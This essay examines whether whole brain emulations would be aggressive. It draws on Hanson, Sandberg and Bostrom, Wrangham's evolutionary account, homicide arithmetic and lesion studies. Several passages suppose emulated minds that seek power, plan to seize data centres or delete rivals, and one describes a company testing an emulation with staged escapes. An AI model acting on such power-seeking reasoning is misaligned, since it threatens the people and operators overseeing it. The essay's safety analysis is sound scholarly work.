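# Would Emulated Minds Be Aggressive? Arguments and Evidence

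## What an emulated mind is, and what counts as aggression

An emulated mind, also called an upload or an em, is a computer program that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. The person whose brain is reproduced is the donor, and the technique is called whole brain emulation. Nobody has yet emulated a human, or even a mouse, but philosophers, economists and neuroscientists have argued for more than thirty years about what emulated people would be like. One of their worries is that emulated people would be dangerous to the biological humans who made them or to one another.

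### From a brain to a program

The standard account of the technique is *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) proposed to scan the structure of a brain in detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on fast enough hardware.

Present scanning methods destroy the brain. Technicians fix the dead tissue chemically, cut it into sections some tens of nanometres thick and image each one with an electron microscope. Sandberg and Bostrom drew on experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most of whom thought a scan would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

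Software then has to trace every neuron through the images, find the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another), sort the cells into types and estimate how each part behaves. Estimating behaviour is the hardest step, because a picture of a synapse does not show how strongly it acts. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, point out that synapses that look alike can behave differently, and that neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin that alter how whole groups of neurons respond, keep changing how the same tissue behaves.

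Once the model exists, a computer updates each part by local rules, so nobody needs to understand how the brain works as a whole. The economist Robin Hanson, in an essay for the magazine Extropy (1994), compared this to porting software, because a programmer who knows the language can move a program to a new machine without knowing how the program works. The model also needs a body to see and act with, either a robot or a simulated body in a virtual environment. Hanson expected that an upload with no connection to the world would "likely go crazy or attempt suicide".

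Emulating a brain requires more than simulating it. A brain in state x(t) at time t, with inputs I, moves to its next state by some rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). Its behaviour is the output O(t) = g(x(t)), which depends on its state. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, a program simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the brain only if it also moves between states by the rule f, apart from differences in how the states are labelled.

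*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference between imitating a person and emulating one with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it has none. The same should hold for anger. We could learn little from a program trained on a mild man's letters about how he would act when cornered, but an emulation of him should act as he would have.

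An emulation would not reproduce the original's behaviour exactly. Sandberg and Bostrom note that a system of only three neurons can become chaotic, so that tiny differences grow and two runs drift apart. They ask that an emulation behave within the range one would expect of the original under the same noise. Calling an emulation aggressive therefore describes its tendencies, just as it does for a person.

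All of this remains far from human scale. Researchers have complete wiring maps of the adult fruit fly brain, and simulations of it reproduce some of the circuits for feeding and grooming. In humans, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest volume mapped down to single synapses is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain, and proofreaders have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Raw computing is much further along. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, ran 86 billion model neurons with 100 trillion synapses on a supercomputer in Shenzhen, about as many of each as in a human brain. The model's large-scale wiring comes from MRI data, but a random-number generator fills in the individual synapses, so it does not reproduce any particular person's brain. Its synapses also never change with experience. Kording and colleagues think the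 field still lacks a large dataset that pairs images of tissue with measurements of how the same tissue behaves. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* predicts the first human brain on a computer "likely in the next few decades", while the philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, allow that fine-grained emulation may not be feasible for decades, if ever.

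We can ask how emulations would behave if emulation works without first settling whether they would be conscious. Sandberg and Bostrom rank degrees of success, and one of the highest is an emulation that can fill a person's social role, at best so well that people who know the original person cannot tell the two apart. They hold that no level up to this one depends on strong metaphysical assumptions, and they list subjective experience as a separate achievement. Hanson similarly argues that if the model acts like the original brain, it must act as if it has feelings, whether or not it does.

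Eric Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, is more sceptical, arguing that whether a wiring diagram is enough to copy a mind depends on which theory of consciousness is right. Anything that does the job of a belief seems to be a belief, but he doubts that the same is true of experiences or motives. His doubt about motives is relevant to aggression because, if rage depends on chemistry that the wiring diagram leaves out, a copy made from the diagram alone will act differently from its donor. That would be a failure of fidelity (how closely the emulation matches the donor), which observers could detect from behaviour alone. Consciousness matters a great deal to whether deleting an emulation is a killing, but much less to whether the emulation will fight back.

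### Copies, speed and saved states

An emulation is data, and whoever controls the hardware can do things with it that nobody can do with a person.

The most consequential feature of emulated minds is that they can be copied. Hanson describes reading out the state of one upload and writing it into a second brain while the first carries on. The two minds start out identical, then diverge as their experiences differ. Copying at many different dates produces a lineage, which Hanson later called a clan: a large family of near and distant relatives, all descended from one donor. Copies need no childhood or schooling, so their numbers can grow as fast as someone can pay for the machines. One donor's disposition, whether violent or gentle, could turn up in a million workers. Hanson also raised the legal question of whom to punish when one copy out of many commits a crime.

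Operators can also run an emulation faster than a brain, so that its subjective time, the time it experiences, passes faster than calendar time. At a speed-up of 1,000, it lives through 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year. Hanson gives the example of an emulation with a body 7 millimetres tall that moves and thinks about 260 times faster than a human being. It would live through more than eight months in one of our days. Hanson guessed that after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years, a mind might go crazy in some unknown way or gradually lose the ability to learn. At his speed-up, an emulation would reach 1,000 subjective years in under four calendar years.

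An operator can pause an emulation, save it and start it again. An emulation restored from a backup loses only its experiences since the last save. The operator can also alter the saved file. Bradley and Saad imagine this in the story of Emma, an emulation whom a company called OpenMind prepares for sale. The company places her in virtual settings that tempt her to act against humanity, and often deceives her into thinking that she has escaped. Whenever she makes an undesirable choice, the company erases her memory, adjusts her parameters and tests her again. It also rolls her back to the states in which she works best, which for office tasks are those in which she believes that she has just had a nap and a holiday. The story is an ethical thought experiment, not a forecast, and OpenMind builds Emma from the averaged scans of thousands of volunteers, so she is not a copy of any one person.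 Still, pausing and restoring her requires only control of the file. Rewriting her values is much harder, because someone has to know which parameters to change.

### Attacks, and harm without an attack

Psychologists usually define aggression as behaviour intended to harm someone who does not want to be harmed, and they distinguish two kinds by motive. Reactive aggression is an angry or fearful attack in response to a provocation or threat, such as a shove in a bar. An emulation would be reactively aggressive if it learned that its operator meant to delete it and wrecked his files in a panic. Proactive aggression is a planned attack to gain something, as in a robbery, and it can be entirely calm. An emulation that spent subjective months preparing to seize a data centre because it wanted the hardware would be proactively aggressive, even if it felt no hostility towards the owners. Real cases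 often mix the two, as when someone responds to a provocation by spending a year planning revenge.

Aggression does not require a body. A human or another emulation could harm an emulation by deleting it, editing it, slowing it down or stealing a copy. Hanson imagined pirates who obtain one copy of an upload and torture millions of duplicates into working as slaves, and he noted that the torture need not leave physical evidence.

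Much harm involves no attack, as an example in Hanson's essay shows. An upload works as a contract lawyer and doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which it might even on a low wage and with a loan to pay off for its own brain and body. The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Wages for contract lawyers fall to near the lowest that any such upload will accept, many of the previous lawyers lose their work, and her copies make up a large fraction of the profession. She may have ruined thousands of people without wishing harm on any of them. If she sabotaged her rivals' hardware to keep them out of the market, that would be aggression.

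The distinction affects which evidence is relevant, though it may not comfort a lawyer who can no longer pay the rent. Facts about rage and fear in the human brain bear on whether emulations would attack anyone, but have almost no bearing on how they would affect wages.

How aggressive an emulation is may also depend on whether the target is a biological human, an unrelated emulation, or a copy of itself. Biological humans would be slower and unable to copy themselves, but they would own the machines at the start. Unrelated emulations would have the same powers as the attacker and would compete with it for work and hardware. A copy would share all of the attacker's memories up to the moment of the split, and might want the same job or spouse. Hanson thought that some families of copies might be very loyal and that others "might fight constantly". Carl Shulman's superorganism, a group of related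 emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims, would be peaceful internally but might be formidable to outsiders.

### Competing intuitions

The most natural expectation is that emulations would be about as safe as people, because they are people. This is an odd standard, since most people never kill anyone but people have fought every war in history. In Bradley and Saad's story, some of the public take comfort from humanity's mostly non-catastrophic record of getting human brains to adopt human values. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) argues more carefully that a machine with a familiar, human-like intelligence would at least be a kind of mind we have experience in dealing with. However, that experience is with people who can't be copied or restored after death.

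Others start from the same premise and draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that a human brain carries drives that evolution put there, while engineers designing a machine from scratch could leave out jealousy, rage and the fear of death. Mineault and colleagues concede much of this. They write that humans wage war and favour their own group, and that a naive copy of the brain would reproduce our weaknesses along with our strengths. They do not think that choosing a donor as admirable as Gandhi would solve the problem. However, leaving rage out of a designed machine would prevent only reactive aggression. The machine could still plan an attack to get something it wanted.

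Both of these views describe the emulation as first scanned. Another view is that competition would then make emulations docile. It rests on a premise in Hanson's essay, that when copying is fast, the main limits on which emulations multiply are economic and political. An employer choosing one worker to copy a million times would presumably reject one who hits colleagues. But much depends on who pays for the copies. In Emma's story, OpenMind prepares special editions of her for militaries and totalitarian regimes.

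The last intuition is that emulations would not stay like people for long. Some might be "gods" in comparison to others, as Hanson put it, and few people have had to cope with that much power. Some might spend subjective decades with little company, or wake up with values that an engineer had adjusted overnight. Mineault and colleagues warn that even a straightforward copy may behave in unintended ways if it gets physical details wrong or receives different inputs, and they note that genetically identical twins can lead very different lives. If this is right, an emulation could start out as safe as its donor and become less safe within a calendar year, during which a fast emulation could live several subjective lifetimes.

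## What an accurate copy would inherit from its donor

Most arguments about whether emulations would be safe rely on the idea that an accurate copy of a brain would start out with its owner's character. We can set the idea out in three steps:

1. How a person is disposed to act depends on the structure of their brain and the state it is in.
2. An accurate emulation has the same structure as the donor's brain and starts in the same state.
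3. So an accurate emulation is disposed, when it starts, to act as the donor was disposed to act at the moment of the scan.

A disposition here is a fact about what someone would do if certain things happened, even if they never do. A man with a bad temper would shout at a driver who cut in front of him, and he still has the bad temper in a week when nobody cuts in. In the notation of the previous section, the update rule f, the output function g and the starting state x(0) together determine how a brain would respond to any series of inputs I, give or take some noise. A copy with the same f, g and x(0) would therefore have the same dispositions as its donor, including how likely the donor would be to hit someone in a given situation.

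Few neuroscientists would dispute that dispositions depend on the brain, but hormones from the rest of the body also affect how irritable someone is. An accurate emulation therefore needs to include these hormones, either as part of its state or as inputs. Since an accurate emulation preserves structure and state by definition, it is hard to deny that it would inherit its donor's dispositions. We can't infer from this how an inaccurate copy would behave.

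The match need not be perfect. Hanson argued in his Extropy essay that a "good enough" model of each small part of the brain should reproduce the same general behaviour, partly because brain states are stable against small disturbances. Small differences would still grow, as they do in any chaotic system, but they should change particular outbursts more than the overall temper. Mineault and colleagues compare this to forecasting, where the climate is predictable over long periods even though the weather is not. An emulation of the bad-tempered man might not shout at the same driver on the same morning, but it should shout about as often and at the same sort of thing.

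### What the argument leaves open

*Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), a paper on whom to upload first, holds that an emulation will begin as an exact replica of the original personality, with the same memories, traits and values. The argument fixes f, g and the initial state x(0), but not the inputs I. Once the emulation receives inputs that the donor never received, its state diverges from the donor's, and its dispositions can too. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, report a standing objection to building safe machines by copying people, which is that the emulated brain may turn out less moral than the physical one because its environment and abilities will be so different.

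Even if an emulation's character never changed, the donor's record might also be a poor guide to its behavior, because a record covers only the circumstances that the person happened to meet. A magistrate who has been fair and mild for forty years, always with a court of appeal above her, might be cruel if nobody could overrule her, and she may not know herself whether she would be. If she would, then a perfectly accurate emulation of her would be cruel in that position too. The argument therefore supports the claim that an emulation would be as safe as its donor, but not the claim that it would be as peaceful as the donor's life has been.

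This matters because emulations would often be in positions no donor has occupied. A background check on the magistrate would be good evidence of how her emulation would behave as a magistrate, but weaker evidence of how it would behave with a thousand copies of itself and control of a data centre.

### Is inheritance good news?

Mineault and colleagues trace the hopeful reading to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 listed three reasons why emulation might be a safer route to human-level machine intelligence than the alternatives. The first is that human minds are familiar. The second, an optimistic version of the inheritance argument, is that emulations should have motives and values like ours. The third is that emulation requires so much scanning equipment that we should have advance warning of it.

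Mineault and colleagues see problems with all three. On values, they call inheritance a "double-edged sword" because an emulation may also inherit aggression and power-seeking. On understanding, they doubt that we could reason well about minds running much faster than our own. Bostrom had reservations too, and Everitt and colleagues cite the same book among works that give reasons why brain-based designs could be less safe. Mineault and colleagues do accept that emulations need only be safer than the other ways of building such a machine to count as an improvement. That is fair, but it makes the answer depend on the alternative. A power-seeking human mind might be better than a machine whose goals nobody understands, but still much worse than building neither.

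Hanson accepts that an upload would start out like its donor, but he claims only that the model will act like the original brain. He then expects uploads' values to shift quickly as some copies multiply and others do not. His essay does predict people who are "basically the same sort of people with the same sort of motivations", but that passage describes biological humans with computers and other gadgets attached, living before anyone has been uploaded. It does not support the view that uploads would keep ordinary human motives.

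*3. Uploading*, a forum post, argues that an upload would have all the desires and drives of a human but would not therefore be safe for humans, because having human desires is different from caring about other people's desires. Two colleagues who both want to be chief executive are in conflict because they want the same thing, and an emulation of either one would want the job for itself. According to the post, societies would never have invented locks or police if humans could be relied on to look after one another's interests. The post also concedes that most people have a conscience and a sense of fairness, apart from a few per cent who are psychopaths.

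That argument seems right, so having human values would not guarantee that an upload is safe for humans. The post also concludes that uploading is more dangerous than artificial intelligence, but that conclusion depends on far more than what uploads inherit. Its bad outcomes involve uploads that have made themselves many times more intelligent and are racing one another to increase their intelligence further. An accurate copy of an ordinary person would, at first, be only as intelligent as that person. If uploading is as dangerous as the post claims, most of the danger comes from what happens after copying.

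### Drives that evolved

Some of the best-known arguments against fearing intelligent machines rest on where the desire for dominance comes from. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) argued that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that it doesn't supply the goals, which in humans come from natural selection. He attributed history's despots and serial killers to selection acting on testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an article for Scientific American. They argued that we tend to associate intelligence with dominance because our ancestors were often violent primates for whom intelligence was a route to social dominance. AI systems never went through natural selection, they wrote, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

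Pinker, Zador and LeCun's argument about designed machines does not extend to emulations, because it depends on the machine having no evolutionary history and an emulation inherits one. If the drive to dominate lies in circuits that selection shaped, an accurate scan will contain those circuits. Anyone persuaded by the argument ought to worry more about emulations than about other intelligent machines.

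None of them was writing about emulations, and they would probably agree. Pinker limits his claim to a system "designed rather than evolved" in *We're told to fear robots* (2018), an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now* printed in Popular Science. In 2015 he also doubted that anyone would bother to duplicate a human being, since engineers did not have to duplicate a horse to build a car. Zador later joined Mineault and colleagues in the paper that warns of inherited aggression and power-seeking, which does not contradict his earlier view.

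Pinker writes that human reasoning comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals "to varying degrees in different specimens". An emulation would inherit only as much of this drive as its donor had, which might be little. Zador and LeCun point out that the drive to dominate also varies with sex in other intelligent animals. Male elephants frequently fight for dominance, while female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Zador and LeCun suggest that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and note that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

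Evolution also produced the traits that keep people peaceful. Affection and guilt evolved, as rage did, and an accurate scan would include them too.

An agent can also have practical reasons to seize things, without any drive to dominate. Everitt and colleagues summarise the claim that agents with very different final goals will want some of the same things as means to those goals, including more resources and their own continued existence. An emulation would have these reasons as well as whatever drive it inherited, so an engineer who found and weakened the circuits for dominance would solve only part of the problem.

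### A calm species that kills

In *Two types of aggression in human evolution* (2018), the anthropologist Richard Wrangham compares humans with our closest relatives on reactive and proactive aggression. He argues that humans are less prone to reactive aggression than chimpanzees are, and in this respect are more like bonobos. He also argues that humans, like chimpanzees but unlike bonobos, are more prone to proactive aggression than many primates are.

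In *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, Wrangham (2019) estimates that wild chimpanzees and bonobos fight members of their own group 100 to 1,000 times as often as humans do. Yet he told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that only a very few species, such as wolves, kill other adults at higher rates than humans.

Wrangham attributes the low temper to self-domestication. Foxes bred purely for docility also develop other features typical of domesticated species. Humans have several of these features, such as short faces and small teeth, and some already appear in the earliest known *Homo sapiens* fossils, from about 315,000 years ago. Wrangham infers that something was removing hot-tempered males from the population. After reviewing nine proposals, he favours what he calls language-based conspiracy. On this account, once weaker men could talk, they could plan together to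 execute a bully who would have beaten any of them alone, and these killings made humans calmer. He admits that the timing of language is speculative and that the idea is hard to test.

Several findings complicate this account. *Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders*, a study that polled experts for a consensus, notes that both types of aggression can occur in one person, which is why some researchers dispute any strict division of people or acts into the two classes. Wrangham himself reports that societies with more war also tend to have more violence between individuals, so the two tendencies do not vary independently. Fieldwork led by the anthropologist Maud Mouginot, described in the University of Minnesota's *Belligerent bonobos*, suggests that bonobos are less gentle than their reputation. This weakens the bonobo as a model of peace but leaves the contrast between humans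 and chimpanzees mostly intact.

If Wrangham is broadly right, a typical emulation would rarely lash out. An operator who insulted it, interrupted it or refused its requests would usually get nothing worse than a complaint. But it would also inherit the ability to plan with others to destroy someone they had agreed was a threat. Tests that provoke an emulation and watch for anger would measure a tendency that is already weak in humans, and could miss the stronger tendency toward planned violence. The origins of human restraint are also worrying. In Wrangham's hunter-gatherers, a man who became a tyrant faced a coalition able to kill him. Selection may have built some of the resulting restraint into the brain, where a scan would capture it, but the scan would not copy the coalition.

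### Who is violent, and for how long

People differ greatly in how violent they are, so the average for the species is a poor guide to a particular donor. Men commit the great majority of homicides. Violent crime is most common in the late teens and twenties, then falls steadily. Among people of the same age and sex, a small minority commits a large share of the violence, and most people never seriously injure anyone.

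Psychologists who follow the same people from childhood into adult life find that these differences last to a moderate degree. More aggressive children tend to become more aggressive adults, but many people change places in the ranking over decades. Suppose that aggressiveness at two dates twenty years apart has a correlation of 0.5. People who start one standard deviation above average will, on average, be half a standard deviation above it twenty years later. The earlier score will predict only a quarter of the variance in the later one (0.5 squared).

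This evidence is useful but limited for emulations. It suggests that a donor's temper will still influence the emulation after many subjective years, but will be far from the only influence. People whose temper stays the same also tend to keep much the same family, town and class, which may explain some of their steadiness. An emulation would lose most of those surroundings on its first day, so its temper might drift faster than a human's would.

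Young men usually become less violent as they get older, through some mixture of maturing biologically and acquiring jobs, spouses and children. If an operator restored the same saved state of a twenty-year-old man at the start of every working day, the emulation would never go through these changes. It would begin each day with whatever tendencies the man had at twenty, for as long as the file was in use.

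### A million emulations at the human rate

It helps to put numbers on the claim that emulations would be as violent as people. The United Nations put the worldwide homicide rate in 2021 at about 5.8 victims per 100,000 people. Suppose that emulations kill at this rate per year of subjective time, with h standing for the rate, N for the number of emulations and s for their speed-up. The number of killings per calendar year is then

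K = N × s × h.

For a million emulations running at human speed, K is 1,000,000 × 1 × 0.000058, or 58 killings a year. If they ran 1,000 times faster, they would still commit 58 killings per subjective year, but 58,000 per calendar year. The calendar-year figure is about an eighth of the 460,000 or so killings a year that the same homicide rate would produce among the roughly 7.9 billion humans alive in 2021.

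These emulations would be no more violent than humans, and each would find its society as dangerous as our world is, on average, for us. Over seventy subjective years, there would be about one killing for every 250 emulations. But those seventy years would pass in under four weeks of calendar time, so a human police force would have to investigate more than 150 killings a day. Over a calendar year, or a thousand subjective years, there would be about one killing for every seventeen emulations.

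The formula also assumes that opportunities for violence increase in proportion to subjective time. This is reasonable for emulations running at the same speed, since they can quarrel with one another as often per subjective year as we do. It is much less reasonable when the potential victim is a biological human. At a speed-up of 1,000, a subjective year lasts less than nine hours for us. In that time, an emulation might receive one insulting email from its human manager and have months to consider its reply. Because humans would provoke emulations so rarely in subjective time, we should expect reactive attacks on humans to rise by much less than a factor of 1,000. The long waits would not prevent planned attacks, however, and would give emulations more time to prepare them.

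### Why the human rate may not carry over

Because somebody will choose the donors, the million emulations would almost certainly not resemble a random sample of the world's population, which is the basis for the figure of 58. For example, if men commit nine killings in ten, a million emulations of ordinary men would commit about 104 killings per subjective year, and a million of ordinary women about 12.

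Copying makes the effect much larger. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a hundred has a high propensity to kill and that this group commits half of all homicides. A million people drawn at random would include about 10,000 of them and would commit 58 killings a year in total. A million copies of a single donor would lack this mix of violent and gentle people, which stays fairly steady in human populations. They would commit about 2,900 killings per subjective year if the donor came from the violent group, and about 29 otherwise. With a donor picked at random, the expected number is still 58, but the actual number would be close to either 29 or 2,900.

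Homicide depends as much on circumstances as on the people involved. Homicide rates differ more than tenfold between countries, and few people would attribute that to differences between brains. The human rate of 5.8 also reflects policing, the courts, and how easy it is to get guns and alcohol. An emulation that works in a virtual office cannot stab or strangle anyone. To delete a colleague, it would need access to the colleague's files, which a sensible operator would restrict. But an emulation that did get such access could delete a thousand colleagues as easily as one. We might therefore see fewer killers than among humans but many more victims per killer, which an average rate would conceal.

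Backups complicate the count further, because they make it unclear what qualifies as a killing. If someone destroys an emulation that was saved an hour ago, the victim may lose only that hour. Hanson thought some uploads would come to regard this as little worse than being too drunk to remember a party. A statistician might reasonably record it as an assault or as property damage. Only destroying every saved state would cause a death of the kind the United Nations counts.

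It is hard to tell whether backups would make violence more common. An attacker has less reason to hold back if it believes the victim will soon be restored, and less to fear from retaliation if it has a backup of its own. But the attack also achieves less, because a restored witness can still testify about anything that happened before the last save, and a restored rival can still compete. An emulation that lost its temper would seldom do permanent harm. One that wanted a rival gone for good would have to find and destroy every backup, probably with help. If Wrangham is right, humans are unusually good at this kind of patient, cooperative killing.

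## What an inaccurate or partial copy could lose

An accurate emulation would inherit its donor's temper, but the first human emulations are unlikely to be accurate. Scanners will miss things, software will trace some fibres to the wrong cell, and engineers will have to guess at much of the chemistry. Most of these mistakes would probably leave an emulation confused or unable to function. The worrying mistakes are those that change its temper but not its memory or intelligence, because people might not notice them.

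How a copying error would affect an emulation's aggression depends on how brains produce attacks. In mammals, small groups of cells deep in the brain can set off an attack, and areas at the front of the brain usually prevent it. An emulation could be more aggressive than its donor if its deep cells were too excitable or its frontal areas had too little influence over them. It could be less aggressive if the deep cells were not active enough.

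### How a brain starts an attack

The deep cells are in the hypothalamus, a small structure that also helps to control hunger, body temperature and mating. Electrically stimulating parts of it makes rats, cats and monkeys attack, according to a 2014 review, *Recent advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression*. But the current also excites any fibres that run past the electrode, so these experiments could not show which cells were responsible.

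Dayu Lin and colleagues got around this problem in *Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus* (2011). They used optogenetics, in which experimenters genetically alter chosen neurons so that light makes them fire. When they shone light on neurons in the ventrolateral part of the ventromedial hypothalamus (VMHvl), male mice attacked other males, females and even inanimate objects. Silencing the same area abolishes natural attacks between males, according to *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression*, a 2017 review that Lin co-wrote. *Ventromedial Nucleus of the Hypothalamus Neurons Under the Magnifying Glass*, a 2021 review, says only that silencing reduces them. The 2021 review also reports that these cells normally fire faster when a strange male enters the cage, and faster still as the encounter turns into a fight. If the stranger is female,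 their firing falls as the pair moves towards mating.

In a mouse, the VMHvl measures about 700 by 400 by 200 to 400 micrometres. That is at most about a tenth of a cubic millimetre, or roughly 0.02% of the brain, so an emulation could copy 99.9% of a mouse's brain exactly and still get the VMHvl completely wrong.

An emulation could also reproduce every connection and still get the strength of the response wrong. *Female mouse tears contain an anti-aggression pheromone* summarises an experiment in which researchers stimulated some of the VMHvl cells at increasing intensity. Weak stimulation made males mount, stronger stimulation made them both mount and attack, and the strongest made them only attack. If those cells responded too strongly in an emulated male mouse, it might attack a female it would otherwise have mounted.

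The timing of brain activity matters too. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (Nair, Karigo and colleagues, 2023) reports a pattern of activity that can rest at many levels. Once something pushes the activity to a new level, it stays near that level for a while. This could explain why an animal remains ready to fight after the provocation has ended.

We can see why an error here would matter with a simple model. Suppose each insult raises a person's anger by one unit, and that anger fades so that a fraction e^(−t/τ) of it remains after time t. If insults arrive at regular intervals T, the level just after each one settles at

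A = 1 / (1 − e^(−T/τ)).

With one insult a minute and τ equal to one minute, A is about 1.6 units. If an emulation mistakenly had a τ of five minutes, A would be about 5.5. The emulation would react to the first insult exactly as its donor would, but after an hour of insults it would be more than three times as angry.

Mice are an imperfect guide to people. *Sexual Dimorphism in Aggression* notes that aggression in mice is almost exclusively male, which isn't true of humans. But a few surgical cases suggest that the human hypothalamus can also set off attacks. In 2002, Boulos-Paul Bejjani and colleagues described a patient with Parkinson's disease who briefly became aggressive during an operation, while surgeons were testing an electrode that had reached the posteromedial hypothalamus. Surgeons have also stimulated this area to treat severe aggression that drugs had failed to control, mostly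 in people with intellectual disabilities. In a series that Angelo Franzini and colleagues published in 2013, six of seven patients improved. These numbers are very small, and there was no control group. But if stimulating one small area can both cause and relieve aggression, we should not expect to predict what a copying error there would do.

### How a brain holds an attack back

According to Berretta, Manni and Soligo (2026), in *Traumatic brain injury, neurobiology of aggression and antisocial behavior*, the amygdala, in the temporal lobe, normally reacts quickly to a threat or an insult. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, then assesses the situation and dampens the reaction if it is out of proportion. If someone treads on a man's foot on a train, his amygdala may react before he realises it was an accident, and his prefrontal cortex stops him from shoving back.

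Wounded soldiers provide some of the best evidence of what happens when this restraint fails. In *Frontal lobe injuries, violence, and aggression*, Grafman, Schwab and colleagues (1996) studied 279 American veterans who had survived penetrating head wounds in Vietnam and 57 without head injuries who had also served there. CT scans showed where each wound was. More than ten years after the injury, a relative or friend of each man, usually his wife, filled in a questionnaire about his behaviour. The researchers scored fifteen items, ranging from being easily annoyed to threatening people and getting into fights.

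Two small groups scored higher for aggression than both uninjured men and men with wounds elsewhere. One group had damage only to the medial frontal cortex, near the midline, and the other had damage only to the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes. The total amount of brain lost had no significant effect. Men with damage only to the front of the temporal lobe, near the amygdala, rated themselves angrier than uninjured men did, but their families did not report more aggression. An error in that area might therefore change how an emulation feels without changing how it treats people.

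Most of the aggression was verbal. Relatives described up to 60% of the patients as easily annoyed, but far fewer were physically violent. In their review, *Neuropsychiatry of frontal lobe dysfunction in violent and criminal behaviour* (2001), Brower and Price report that about 14% of the Vietnam veterans with frontal injuries fought or damaged property, compared with about 4% of the uninjured men. The risk was three and a half times as high for the men with frontal injuries, but about 86% of them did neither.

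Crime was even rarer. Five of 144 British veterans of the Second World War with penetrating head injuries committed offences, and all five had damage limited to the frontal lobes. Fewer than 5% of Finnish veterans with frontal injuries had a criminal conviction, and only one had committed a violent offence. Brower and Price add that even the Vietnam figures may exaggerate the wound's effect, because the study did not report whether the men had been aggressive before it, drank, or had steady work. They also mention two patients who became less impulsive and antisocial after a frontal injury.

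If a copying error acts like a frontal wound, the most likely result is an emulation that is irritable but not violent. But the 86% were men with different wounds and different lives, whereas all the copies of one faulty emulation would share its fault, so they would tend to be either all violent or all merely irritable.

Frontal damage mostly affects reactive aggression. Brower and Price describe brain scans of 41 people charged with murder or manslaughter. Those who had killed in a burst of emotion had less prefrontal activity than the controls, while those who had killed in a controlled way, to get something, had about as much as the controls. So a faulty prefrontal cortex might make an emulation lash out, but an intact one wouldn't necessarily prevent it from planning a murder.

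### Scattered damage with the same result

Most people with frontal injuries do not become violent, and some people with injuries elsewhere do. In *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, Darby, Horn and colleagues (2017) studied 17 people who began to commit crimes after a brain lesion. They used scans of healthy people to find which regions normally work together with each damaged spot. The lesions were in many places, but all were linked to a single network. This network includes regions that people use to make moral decisions and to work out what others are thinking, but not those for empathy or cognitive control. Another 23 cases, in which it was less certain that the lesion came before the crimes, fitted the same pattern.

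Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression finds two distinct network injury patterns*, used the same method on 61 lesions that doctors had linked to new aggression, and found two networks instead of one. Fourteen lesions were connected to a network centred on the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps regulate motivation. The other 47 were connected to one centred on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which helps people restrain themselves, and 25 of those 47 patients had committed crimes. Where the case reports gave enough detail to judge, most of the aggression was reactive. This support for Darby's result is only partly independent, since 29 of the patients had also been in Darby's study.

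The studies included only patients who had become aggressive or criminal, so they cannot show how many people with the same lesions did not. Doctors also tend to write up a case only when they see a connection, as one scientist noted in comments the Science Media Centre collected on Darby's paper. Michael Fox, one of Darby's co-authors, told the Harvard Gazette in 2017 that the predictive value of the approach was still unknown. *The origins of evil*, a 2022 reanalysis of the original 17 lesions, found that their networks overlapped only weakly when the researchers used scans of people performing tasks instead of resting.

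Even if an engineer knew every connection that the software had traced wrongly, nobody could tell her whether the emulation would be more violent than the donor. She could at least decide which connections to check most carefully. *Brain injuries linked to criminal behavior highlight importance of white matter tract damage* (Dolan, 2025) reports a study of the right uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that joins the frontal and temporal lobes. Damage to this bundle was more common in people who became criminals after a lesion, especially violent criminals. Tracing errors also seem most likely in long fibres, since the software has to follow them through many thousands of sections and can lose them in any one.

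### What a wiring map leaves out

Even a perfect connectome, a map of every neuron and connection, would not be enough to predict how strongly the amygdala responds at a given moment, because that also depends on neuromodulators. According to Berretta and colleagues, serotonin makes it easier for the prefrontal cortex to restrain the amygdala, while noradrenaline makes events feel more urgent. Acetylcholine is harder to model, because it inhibits some amygdala neurons when they are quiet and excites them when they are already active. A connectome could show the fibre that delivers the acetylcholine, but not which of these effects it will have.

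Differences in this chemistry may help explain why similar wounds affect people differently. A 2011 follow-up on the Vietnam veterans by Grafman's group linked aggression after injury both to the location of the wound and to MAO-A, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down serotonin and related chemicals (described in Kessler Foundation's *Study Finds Link Between Brain Injury and Aggression*, 2011). Two emulations with the same wiring fault might therefore differ in temper if their makers modelled this enzyme differently.

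A brain scan also misses hormones from the rest of the body, which affect the cells that start attacks in mice. According to *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression*, nearly all VMHvl cells that carry one of the two main sex-hormone receptors also carry the other, and these cells seem to drive aggression. An emulation would need these receptors and a simulated bloodstream to supply them with hormones.

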